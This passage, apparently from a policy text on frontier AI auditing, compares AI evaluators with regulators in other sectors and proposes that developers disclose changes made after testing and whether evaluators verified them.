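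The Belfer Center compares evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework for AVERI's assurance levels, makes a similar comparison with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. To follow a rule on responses, a developer could easily add to its access statement what it changed after the test and whether the evaluator had checked the change.
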